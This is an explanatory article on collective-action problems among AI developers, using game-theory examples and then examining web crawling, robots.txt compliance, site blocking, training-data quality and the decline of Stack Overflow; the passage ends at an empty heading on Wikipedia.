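# Collective-action problems among AI developers over shared data, compute and safety margins

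## How a firm's private gain can exceed its share of a common cost

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, researchers and capital, but they also share resources that none of them owns. They train their models on text from the public web, draw power from regional grids, and rely on a shared margin of safety, which is the distance between the precautions they take and the point at which a serious accident becomes likely. A company that uses more of one of these resources keeps the gain, while the cost spreads across its rivals and often people outside the industry. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off than if they had all held back.

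The theory developed from the study of pastures, fisheries and polluted rivers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied it to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three worked at OpenAI. They argued that competition could push these companies to spend less on safety than they would like. The argument depends on an advantage to being first, and they concede that late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers. They therefore describe the paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios rather than a forecast.

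### The condition

The best-known illustration of the problem is the biologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a hypothetical pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal receives all the proceeds of its sale, a gain of nearly +1. The extra grazing damages the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. So he keeps adding animals. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and together they ruin the pasture.

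A little algebra makes this exact. Let *b* be what a firm gains from some action, *c* the total cost of that action, and *N* the number of firms that share the cost equally. The firm itself bears *c/N*, so it acts whenever *b* is larger than *c/N*. The action does more harm than good whenever *b* is smaller than *c*. A collective-action problem exists when both hold:

*c/N* < *b* < *c*

Suppose four firms can each take an action that earns the firm $40 million but causes $100 million in damage, split equally among the four. Each firm acts because the $40 million exceeds its $25 million share of the damage. If all four act, the damage totals $400 million and each firm bears $100 million of it. Each firm then loses $60 million, which it would have avoided if none had acted.

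| Other firms that act | This firm's result if it acts | This firm's result if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | −25 |
| 2 | −35 | −50 |
| 3 | −60 | −75 |

In every row, a firm does better by 15 if it acts. When all four act, a firm that holds back alone moves from minus 60 to minus 75 and spares each of the other three only 25. All four acting is therefore an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no single party gains by changing its own choice alone. The problem gets worse with more firms. With twenty, each firm's share of the damage from its own action falls to 5, so any gain between 5 and 100 gives every firm a reason to act, even though all would be better off if none did.

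### When outsiders bear most of the cost

If 70 of the 100 in costs from each action falls on people outside the industry, the four firms bear the other 30, or 7.5 each. If all four act, each gains 40, bears 30 in costs and ends up 10 ahead. The firms prefer this to mutual restraint, so even an agreement they all kept would no longer stop the action. Outsiders lose 280, while the firms gain a combined 40 after costs.

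Economists call a cost like this, which falls on others and stays out of the firm's accounts, an externality. It can make the industry optimum, the outcome that is best for the firms jointly, differ from the social optimum, which also counts harm to everybody else. With these numbers, the two are the same as long as the firms together bear more than 40 of every 100. Below that point, what is best for each firm is also best for the firms jointly, but it harms the public.

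A price war, by contrast, hurts every firm in it and mostly benefits customers, as Askell and colleagues point out. Antitrust law exists partly to stop firms from cooperating to avoid such competition. Whether cooperation among competitors is good for the public therefore depends on what they cooperate on. On safety, a company's incentive to prevent a disaster depends heavily on how much the disaster would hurt the company. A company cannot lose more than it has, so its share of the damage is likely to be smallest in the largest disasters.

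### Common pools, public goods and shared hazards

Economists call a resource "common-pool" when it is hard to keep people from using it and each person's use leaves less for the rest. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give ocean fish stocks as an example in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The table above describes such a resource if "acting" means taking more.

It is also hard to keep anyone from using a public good, but one firm's use leaves no less for the others. Each firm is tempted to let the others pay for it. Suppose a firm can spend 40 on a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models, and the method, once published, is worth 25 to each of the four firms, including the one that paid.

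| Other firms that pay for such work | This firm's result if it pays | This firm's result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 35 | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 75 |

Not paying always leaves a firm better off by 15, although all four would gain 60 if everyone paid. This is free-riding, and Blomquist and colleagues expect it to make markets under-provide AI safety, because the benefits spread to everyone while the costs stay with the company that incurs them. The philosopher Tim Juvshik saw the same problem in the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause their most advanced training for six months. Juvshik observed in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* that companies that ignored the letter would get ahead and would also enjoy whatever safety the others' pause produced.

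The firms would need no agreement if one of them were large enough to receive 50 of the 100 in benefits, because it would pay the 40 by itself and let the rest free-ride. The economist Mancur Olson called parties in this position a "privileged group", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states might fill this role for AI safety. They add that states acting alone could also provoke one another into racing.

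A shared hazard is a chance of a loss that would fall on everyone at once. Suppose an accident would cost each of the four firms 500, and each firm that skips a round of testing saves 40 and adds five percentage points to the chance of the accident. Each skipped round then has an expected cost of 25 per firm and 100 in all, so, as in the pasture, the firm that skips gains while the group loses. The damage is harder to notice than in the pasture, where a herdsman can see the grass thinning, because a firm that skips its tests sees the 40 in its accounts every year and in most years sees no accident.

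Adding up the risks this way also assumes that each firm's carelessness contributes to the total independently of the others'. Sometimes an industry is only as safe as its least careful member, and the firms then face a different strategic problem.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by taking more, whatever the others do. The name comes from a story about two suspects, questioned in separate rooms by the police, who each do better by confessing whether or not the other confesses. The four-firm example has this structure. In the two-firm version below, a firm that acts gains 40 and causes damage of 60, which the two firms share equally. Each cell lists Firm A's result first.

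| | B holds back | B acts |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −30, 10 |
| A acts | 10, −30 | −20, −20 |

Whatever A expects of B, acting leaves A better off by 10.

A hazard may instead depend on the least careful firm. Skipping tests still saves a firm 40, but both firms face an expected loss of 60 whether one or both of them skip the tests.

| | B holds back | B acts |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −60, −20 |
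| A acts | −20, −60 | −20, −20 |

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together. A does best to hold back if B holds back, and to act if B acts. The game therefore has two equilibria, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A believes that B will hold back with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is −60(1 − *p*) from holding back and −20 from acting, so holding back is better when *p* exceeds two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, acting is better for A whatever the value of *p*.

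Askell and colleagues define a collective-action problem broadly enough to include both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. They started with a stricter definition from the social theorist Jon Elster, under which defecting must be better for each party whatever the others do, and loosened it so that defecting need only be better given what each party expects the others to do. They regard the stag hunt as the easier problem because any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt. People who model AI developers disagree about which game the developers are in.

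### Hardin's remedy and Ostrom's reply

Hardin opened his essay with the nuclear arms race, in which both sides gained military power and lost security. Two experts he quoted thought this dilemma had no technical solution. Hardin did not expect appeals to conscience to work either. We accept compulsory taxes, he wrote, because "voluntary taxes would favor the conscienceless." He recommended private ownership of pastures, so that whoever overgrazes the land bears the loss. Nobody can fence off air or rivers, so for pollution he wanted laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. He called his approach "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and one of his examples was the parking meter, which lets anyone park but charges more for longer stays.

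The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, thought Hardin had assumed away the most interesting possibility, that people who share a resource might talk and change the rules they live under. The suspects in the prisoner's dilemma can't do this because the police keep them apart. Fishers and irrigators can, though whether they succeed has to be studied case by case. Ostrom and her colleagues reviewed hundreds of case studies and found many groups that had kept a resource productive for generations without a private owner or a government manager. Other groups failed, particularly where the users were strangers who could not communicate, and laboratory experiments showed much the same pattern.

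Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful groups had in common and had to give the idea up, because the rules varied so much from place to place. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* she settled for eight broader regularities, which she called design principles:

1. Clear boundaries define the resource and the people who may use it.
2. Rules fit local conditions, and those who benefit more carry more of the cost.
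3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch both the resource and its users, and answer to the users.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, governance works in nested layers.

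The account of her work in the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* stresses that users break rules more readily when outsiders or a few powerful insiders impose them, and that insiders are better monitors than outsiders.

Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, examined how far Ostrom's principles apply beyond villages, to global resources and the risks of emerging technologies, and concluded that they transfer fairly well but need amending. Stern notes that in Ostrom's cases, the people who overused the resource also suffered the harm. In global commons, the harm falls mostly on others, often on another continent or in a later generation. As in the earlier case of the 70 in every 100, this leaves the main users with little reason to write strict rules for themselves. Stern discards the principle about boundaries, keeps most of the others while listing the obstacles to each,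 and adds some of his own, including investment in science. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* is more optimistic and argues that the underlying logic is the same at both scales.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, fit neither description well. Like the irrigators Ostrom studied, they are few and know a good deal about one another. But much of the harm they could do would fall on outsiders, and trial and error is a poor way to learn when an error could be catastrophic.

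### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues reduce a firm's decision to a single comparison. Write *R* for its result when both firms hold back, *S* when it alone holds back, *T* when it alone acts, and *D* when both act. With *p* again the probability that the other firm holds back, restraint is rational when

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *pT* + (1 − *p*)*D*

Each of their five factors changes one term. The examples are from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same research for a general audience.

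| Factor | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | raises *p* | companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | raises *R* | early safety norms prevent failures and misuse |
| Low exposure | raises *S* | a maker of lead-free electronics loses little if a rival keeps using lead, because the EU market is closed to the rival |
| Low advantage | lowers *T* | a USB connector that departs from the standard fits almost nothing |
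| Shared downside | lowers *D* | the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident |

Cooperating here means taking adequate precautions. The companies go on competing in everything else, as OpenAI is careful to say.

Trust is the factor that companies can most easily advertise, but more trust (a higher *p*) leads to restraint only if *R* is larger than *T*, meaning that a firm would rather hold back alongside its rival than take advantage of it. In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* is larger, and a firm that fully trusts its rival to hold back has a better opportunity to take advantage of it. The other factors therefore have to change the payoffs before trust can produce restraint. Askell and colleagues stress that the five factors are closely linked, since better payoffs give each firm more reason to expect restraint from the other, and a loss of trust on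 one side feeds a loss on the other.

They also ask why drug companies, which care just as much about reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers already make those companies bear much of the cost of harm from unsafe products. In the inequality, this mainly means a lower *T*.

### What an arrangement can change

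An arrangement meant to end a collective-action problem has to change the equilibrium, and there are a limited number of ways to do that. The four-firm example, in which the firms bear all of the damage, can be used to quantify each way.

The parking meter works by charging a price. Each firm does better by 15 if it acts than if it holds back, so any charge above 15 stops all four. A charge of 75, the damage that one firm's action does to the other three, also makes each firm weigh the full cost of acting. A firm that stood to gain 120 would pay the charge and go ahead, as it should, because its gain exceeds the total cost of 100. A quota limits the amount directly. Whoever sets it needs to know how much the resource can stand but doesn't need to put a money value on the harm. However, a flat quota also stops the firm that would gain 120, unless firms can trade their allowances.

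Reducing the number of users raises the share of the damage that each one bears. If an action gains a firm 40 and causes 100 in damage, two firms that split the damage equally each bear 50, so both hold back without any rule. Private ownership is the limiting case, with one owner bearing the users' entire share. But having fewer competitors usually raises prices, and it doesn't protect outsiders. If outsiders bear 70 of the 100, even a monopolist loses only 30 by acting, which is less than its gain of 40, so it goes ahead.

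Charges and quotas both require someone to monitor the firms. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the fine has to exceed 150 to outweigh an advantage of 15. The groups Ostrom studied managed with much lighter penalties, partly because neighbours working the same canal notice most breaches.

Repeated dealings can restrain firms without an inspector. Suppose the firms face the same choice every year, and once any firm acts, all of them will act in every later year. A breach earns a firm 15 now and costs it 60 in each later year, so holding back pays for any firm that values next year's money at a fifth or more of this year's. The threat works only if breaches are discovered and the firms keep facing the same choice. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress in AI would make development more like a single round, which would remove much of the reason to behave well early. The threat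 also fails when outsiders bear most of the cost, because the firms then prefer everyone acting to everyone holding back.

Assurance about what others are doing can move firms from the bad equilibrium to the good one in an assurance game without changing any payoffs, but it becomes harder to give as the number of firms grows. For the hazard that depends on the least careful firm, holding back is worthwhile only if the chance that every rival does so exceeds two thirds. If each of three rivals is independently 85 percent likely to hold back, that chance is about 61 percent, and a prudent firm skips its tests. If each is 90 percent likely, the chance is about 73 percent, and the same firm runs them.

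## Crawling the open web until sites close it

The public web has the best-documented record of overuse among the resources that AI developers share. Developers collect its pages with crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. They also use the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2008. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that filtered versions of this archive supplied over 80 percent of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama.

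Developers also collect pages on demand. When someone asks a chatbot about yesterday's election, the system may consult a search index or fetch a news page and use the text to write its answer. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, recorded a more than fifteen-fold rise in this user-triggered fetching during 2025.

### The old bargain with search engines

For about thirty years, sites let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent readers back. *Your site, your rules*, a Cloudflare article by Lee and Becker, sums up the deal as "we crawl you, and you get referrals". A site that wanted to keep a crawler out could name it in robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages each crawler may fetch. Crawlers didn't have to obey the file, but the major search engines did.

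An AI-written answer gives the reader less reason to visit the page behind it. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults, including 68,879 Google searches. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to results pages with an AI summary and in 15 percent of visits to pages without one. When there was a summary, they clicked a source cited in it 1 percent of the time. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new access protocol, notes that Pew does not claim the summaries caused the difference. Pew also had to rerun the searches later to work out who had probably seen an AI summary.

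Cloudflare measures the imbalance by dividing the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch by the number of visitors its services send back. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reports that Anthropic's crawlers fetched 286,000 pages per visitor in January 2025 and 38,000 in July. SEOmator, a company that sells search-optimisation tools, continues the series with Cloudflare's data in its *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026).

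| Pages fetched per visitor sent | January 2026 | May | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47,779 | 12,874 | 1,914 | 482 |
| OpenAI | 1,309 | 1,066 | 256 | 775 |
| Perplexity | 112 | 139 | 296 | 4,056 |
| Mistral | 23 | 51 | 29,944 | no visitors counted |
| Google | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

These figures are rough. Cloudflare can count a visit only if the browser reports which site the visitor came from, and in October ChatGPT's links largely stopped passing that on. SEOmator saw visits from ChatGPT to its own site rise by 48 percent that month, so OpenAI's 775 is too high. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells tools for blocking crawlers and runs a marketplace where sites charge for access. Still, the gap between Google and the AI companies is probably too wide for missing referrals to explain.

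### Why one developer's restraint does not keep a site open

Crawlers tend to cost a site more per page than human readers do. Large sites keep copies of popular pages in regional caches close to their readers, but AI crawlers often request pages that hardly anyone reads, which must come from the main data centres. According to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, attributed about 35 percent of its page views but over 65 percent of its resource-intensive requests to AI bots.

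Small organisations have less spare server capacity. The Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, publishes regional water-quality data, encourages people to use it and offers tools for downloading it in bulk. Its site received over 150,000 page requests in 20 days, enough to slow it down for human visitors. Hoetzlein (2025), in *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with LOGRIP*, estimated that AI crawlers and other bots made 80 to 95 percent of these requests. The estimate is based on the timing and origin of the requests, which distinguish bots from people but not AI crawlers from other bots. A conventional per-visitor rate limit would have allowed most of the requests, but together they overloaded the server.

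Crawling uses up the capacity of a site's servers and the owner's willingness to keep the site open. It leaves the text of the page intact, whereas grazing uses up grass.

Suppose that a site gains $400 a month from being open to AI crawlers, and that twenty crawlers each cost it $30 a month in traffic and lost readers. The total cost of $600 exceeds the gain, so the owner shuts all of them out. If one developer withdraws its crawler, the cost falls to $570 and the owner still shuts out the rest. Seven would have to withdraw before it paid to stay open. The developer that withdrew also goes without pages that its rivals collected before the site closed.

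Until sites close to crawlers, their owners bear nearly all of the burden of crawling, so it is an externality before it becomes a problem among developers. Developers also keep whatever they have already copied, so each has a reason to crawl early if it expects sites to close.

This argument holds only if site owners respond to total crawling. They could instead use robots.txt to shut out only the heaviest crawlers, which would reward restraint, but there is little sign that they do. On 26 October 2026 Cloudflare scanned 4,367 robots.txt files from leading sites, and SEOmator reports that 567 of them restricted ClaudeBot, second only to GPTBot with 639. Anthropic's ratio had improved about a hundredfold since January, yet the number of files restricting ClaudeBot had risen by 94 in three weeks, although the scan also covered 110 more files. Mistral's crawler was not among the 40 most often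 restricted, even though Cloudflare had detected no visitors sent back by Mistral since August.

Site owners seem to block the crawlers they have heard of. Some copy a ready-made list, and others leave robots.txt to their site's software. Some owners object to any AI training on their work, so lighter crawling would not change their minds. A licence can make a difference. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some publishers that had licensing agreements with OpenAI, including the *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, admitted its crawlers while refusing those of its competitors.

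### How much of the web has closed

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the first large audit, examined about 14,000 web domains behind three public collections of training text derived from Common Crawl: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. One sample contained the domains that supplied the most text, and another contained 10,000 domains drawn at random. The audit used monthly snapshots of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024, taken from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old versions of web pages.

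In mid-2023, sites that completely shut out at least one of the tracked crawlers supplied about 1 percent of the tokens (the word fragments into which developers divide text) in the three collections. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7 percent. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year, and news sites were prominent among those that closed. The steep rise began right after OpenAI and Google announced names that sites could use to refuse AI training.

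The totals overstate what any single developer lost, because a site counts as closed if it blocks even one crawler. Among the largest sources in C4, sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9 percent of the tokens, while those that blocked Anthropic held 13.3 percent, Cohere 4.9 percent and Meta 4.1 percent. Longpre and colleagues observe that this unevenness favours lesser-known developers.

Later studies counted sites instead of tokens. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti downloaded robots.txt files from the million most visited websites in September 2025. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) surveyed about 3.4 million ordinary sites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German addresses in October 2026 and looked for any machine-readable or written refusal of AI training.

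| Sites | Date | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most visited | September 2025 | complete block on GPTBot | 25.2% |
| 1 million most visited | September 2025 | complete block on GPTBot | 10.6% |
| 4,367 leading sites with a robots.txt | October 2026 | any restriction on GPTBot | 14.6% |
| Listed German sites | October 2026 | any opt-out from AI training | 0.70% |
| Listed Czech sites | October 2026 | any opt-out from AI training | 3.82% |

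Most of the web remains open, but popular sites are more likely to have closed. In the five countries Lawenda studied, sites on a standard popularity list opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest. Blocking also varies with a site's content. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 4 percent of shopping sites blocked GPTBot, presumably because they want chatbots to have information about their products.

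Even these figures miss some closures. Lawenda took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, which seldom records a site that blocks its crawler. To measure the effect, he also drew 10,000 addresses at random from the official Slovak register. In that sample, 4.30 percent of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94 percent on the Common Crawl list, so the list understated the opt-out rate by about a third. The figures also miss sites that block crawlers through their network provider, because those blocks don't appear in robots.txt.

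### What stays open

The publishers that take the most care over their content also seem the most likely to refuse AI crawlers. This would be a case of what economists call adverse selection, in which the members who choose to leave a pool differ from those who stay. In insurance, for example, a price rise can drive out the healthiest customers and leave the company with the costliest.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. Including working sites without the file, the shares are about 58 and 7 percent. The rate for reputable sites rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent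 in May 2025, while the rate for misinformation sites stayed below 10 percent.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the same ratings and found a similar pattern. Of the outlets with high factual accuracy, 55.4 percent blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4 percent of those with mixed accuracy and 3.7 percent of those with low accuracy. They then looked for an effect in FineWeb, a widely used collection of training text derived from Common Crawl. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of tokens from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent, and the share of hyperpartisan material rose.

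The evidence that training data have become worse overall is weaker. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used a language model to score FineWeb for educational quality, and the share of text that passed the threshold rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterwards. Adverse selection makes good text scarcer, but how much this degrades a model depends on what the developer does about it, such as filtering the text it collects or giving reliable sources more weight.

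Some of those who lose access when sites block crawlers have never trained a commercial model. Researchers use Common Crawl to study the web, but a site owner who blocks its crawler to keep out AI companies keeps the researchers out too. Longpre and colleagues found that 13.3 percent of the tokens in C4's largest sources came from sites closed to Common Crawl, and the same share came from sites closed to Anthropic. The Internet Archive, which preserves pages for the public, had lost access to 3.2 percent.

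Small developers are exposed for a similar reason. A start-up without its own crawler has to rely on Common Crawl, and it is in a poor position to negotiate with hundreds of publishers. It can still use copies of pages collected before sites closed them. Over 20 percent of the text that FineWeb's educational subset gathered before 2024 came from pages that sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. But the start-up lacks anything those sites have published since they closed.

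### Robots.txt as an unenforced norm

Robots.txt lacks the monitors and penalties that the groups Ostrom studied had, so compliance depends on whether a developer values its reputation and the goodwill of site owners more than the pages it would gain by ignoring the file. Developers whose training crawlers identify themselves often seem to comply. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies, by Liu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the file. Kim and colleagues also found that compliance fell as the rules became stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

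On-demand fetching has weakened the norm further. OpenAI says that because a person initiates these requests, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Anthropic makes no such exception. The robots.txt standard covers crawlers but doesn't address user-triggered fetches.

Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues asked AI search services about pages on two websites the researchers ran, and recorded every request. Anthropic's fetcher read robots.txt before fetching pages, while OpenAI's never requested the file. The fetcher xAI used identified itself as an ordinary browser. It sent a median of six requests per question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks. None of the services waited when the server returned an instruction to retry after ten seconds.

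The two sites' robots.txt files allowed access to everyone, so Chen and colleagues could not have caught anyone fetching a forbidden page. They saw neither OpenAI nor xAI request the file, and concluded from this that neither company honours it. The inference is weaker for xAI, because its fetcher looks like a browser and the researchers had no way to trace a robots.txt request to it.

Even a company that follows robots.txt can obtain a page indirectly. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that showed each visiting crawler different invented details, such as a person's home town. They asked 18 chatbots about the sites and used the details in their answers to identify which crawler had supplied them. Chatbots often repeated details that only a search engine's crawler had received. Once a page was in an index, adding a rule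 to robots.txt or even taking the site offline did little to keep it out of the answers.

A company therefore still benefits from breaking the norm, particularly if it disguises its fetcher or buys its results from a search engine. A company that identifies itself and complies loses access to pages that its competitors can get.

### Blocking by default

A network provider such as Cloudflare sits between a site and its visitors and can refuse their requests. In July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) describes this as a default for new domains that covers training crawlers, while Lawenda describes it as a question that Cloudflare asks the owners of new domains.

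Site owners have their own collective-action problem. An owner who blocks alone gives up whatever visibility AI answers bring, and developers hardly notice one missing site. A provider can help by setting a default that withdraws thousands of sites at once. Lawenda found that opt-outs appear on 60 to 95 percent of a vendor's sites when the vendor switches them on by default, but on at most 2.1 percent when owners must do so themselves. In August or September 2026, the shop platform Shoptet appears to have added a line refusing AI training to its customers' files. That line accounts for 78 percent of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 70 percent on the Slovak one. Shoptet could remove it just as easily, and many shop owners may not know that they have opted out.

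Unlike a line in robots.txt, a block by the network provider changes the incentive to crawl, because a crawler that the provider recognises gets nothing. It also gives crawlers a reason to disguise themselves. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of xAI's requests and found that only 38 came from hosting companies, which makes such traffic hard to distinguish from that of human readers. Cryptographic signatures would let a site verify who sent a request, but SEOmator reports that only 0.1 percent of about 115,000 leading domains supported one such system, Web Bot Auth, in October 2026.

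Google's main crawler, Googlebot, gathers pages for both search and AI training, so a site owner who blocks it disappears from Google's results. Googlebot made 4.5 percent of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in 2025, slightly more than all other AI bots combined. Google offers a separate opt-out from AI training, but this relies on robots.txt. Cloudflare announced new defaults from 15 September 2026 that would block training and agent crawlers on pages with advertising. eWeek's *Deadline Set* reports that Cloudflare would classify a mixed-purpose crawler by everything it does. A company that uses one crawler for search and training would therefore risk losing access to those pages for search too, which gives it a reason to use separate crawlers.

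### Common standards and the courts

Robots.txt identifies crawlers by name, so a site owner who objects to AI training has to know every crawler that collects pages for training. Newer standards let owners refuse a particular use of their pages instead. The TDM Reservation Protocol does this for text and data mining. Content Signals, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that can refuse training while allowing search. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, also set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025.

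Owners have adopted these standards mainly where a vendor adopted them on the owners' behalf. Lawenda found that Content Signals carried 81 percent of Czech opt-outs, largely because of the vendor Shoptet, while the TDM protocol was the main signal for at most 1.73 percent in any of the five countries. A clearer statement of the owner's wishes makes a breach easier to prove, which matters if a court will act on it, but it doesn't make ignoring those wishes any less profitable.

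European law gives such statements some force. The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible pages unless the rights holder has reserved those rights "by machine-readable means", and the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. Lawenda, citing a 2025 judgment of the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg, considers it unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the owner's decision. Most opt-outs on the Czech and Slovak lists come from such defaults, so their legal force depends on the answer.

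Sites have had less legal protection in the United States. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that scraping pages open to the public probably does not violate the main US anti-hacking statute. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, so a contract can still bind a scraper that has accepted one. Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service restricting crawling covered 45 percent of the tokens in C4, but that most crawlers ignored them.

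Under such laws, whether scraping against an owner's wishes is profitable depends on the damages and the chance of getting caught. Better tracing raises that chance. By planting invented details, Seiden and colleagues showed that an outsider can sometimes link a chatbot's answer to a crawler its operator never disclosed.

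## Keeping up the supply of new human writing

Crawling doesn't use up the text already on the web, but the supply of new writing can shrink if people stop posting answers that a chatbot gives faster, or stop editing an encyclopedia that fewer people visit. Human writing can also become a smaller share of the web as model output grows. Each developer keeps the customers its chatbot attracts, but all developers lose human text they could have used to train later models.

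### Stack Overflow and Reddit

The steepest decline is at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions for free. Its users posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports 3,862 questions in December 2025, 78 percent fewer than a year earlier.

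*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) was an early attempt to measure ChatGPT's part in this. It compares Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early chatbot was less useful. In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posting on Stack Overflow fell 15.6 percent relative to these forums. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs revised the estimate to 25 percent in the version they published in 2024.

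The main rival explanation is that Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) also point out in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow.

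Ibrahim and Zaki compared monthly posts in 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on matters such as law or computer trouble, with those in 90 hobby communities. They used the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose 5.1 percent relative to the hobby communities, and the 95 percent confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 3.4 percent.

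Six communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, lost 18 percent of their posts relative to the hobby group, but this does not appear to be an effect of AI. Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the calculation 66 times at earlier dates and found that these communities had been losing about 18 percent a year for at least five years before ChatGPT existed.

AI-written posts could in principle be hiding a fall in human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 posts through a detector and estimated that by 2024–25 the AI-written share had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. Hiding even the 8.3 percent fall that an earlier Reddit study reported would take a difference of 5.1 points. Some of the estimates' uncertainty ranges extend past 5.1 points, so a hidden fall is unlikely but still possible.

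People have therefore not stopped asking one another for advice in general, but the recent fall in questions at Stack Overflow is too large to be a continuation of its earlier gradual decline. The site lost about two fifths of its peak volume in the eight years before ChatGPT, and almost 99 percent of the remainder in the four years after. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent, or 10,669 a month, after ChatGPT's release, while posts that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent, or 1,672 a month. Those figures imply roughly 120,000 questions a month before the release.

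The missing questions are also the ones a chatbot answers best. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to grade a sample of Python questions by difficulty. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions had fallen from a third to 7 percent, and the share of advanced ones had risen from 15 to 54 percent. Easy questions declined mainly in topics on which Stack Overflow already had many posts.

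These are shares of a much smaller total. If they hold for the whole site, advanced questions also fell, from about 18,000 a month to about 2,000 by the end of 2025. Losing those probably matters more for future models than losing easy questions, many of which would have repeated questions that already had answers. Programmers still run into new bugs, but they now describe them to a chatbot, and the company that runs it may keep the conversation. If it does, knowledge that any AI developer could once have copied from Stack Overflow stays with the developers that have the most users.

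### Readers and editors at Wikipedia

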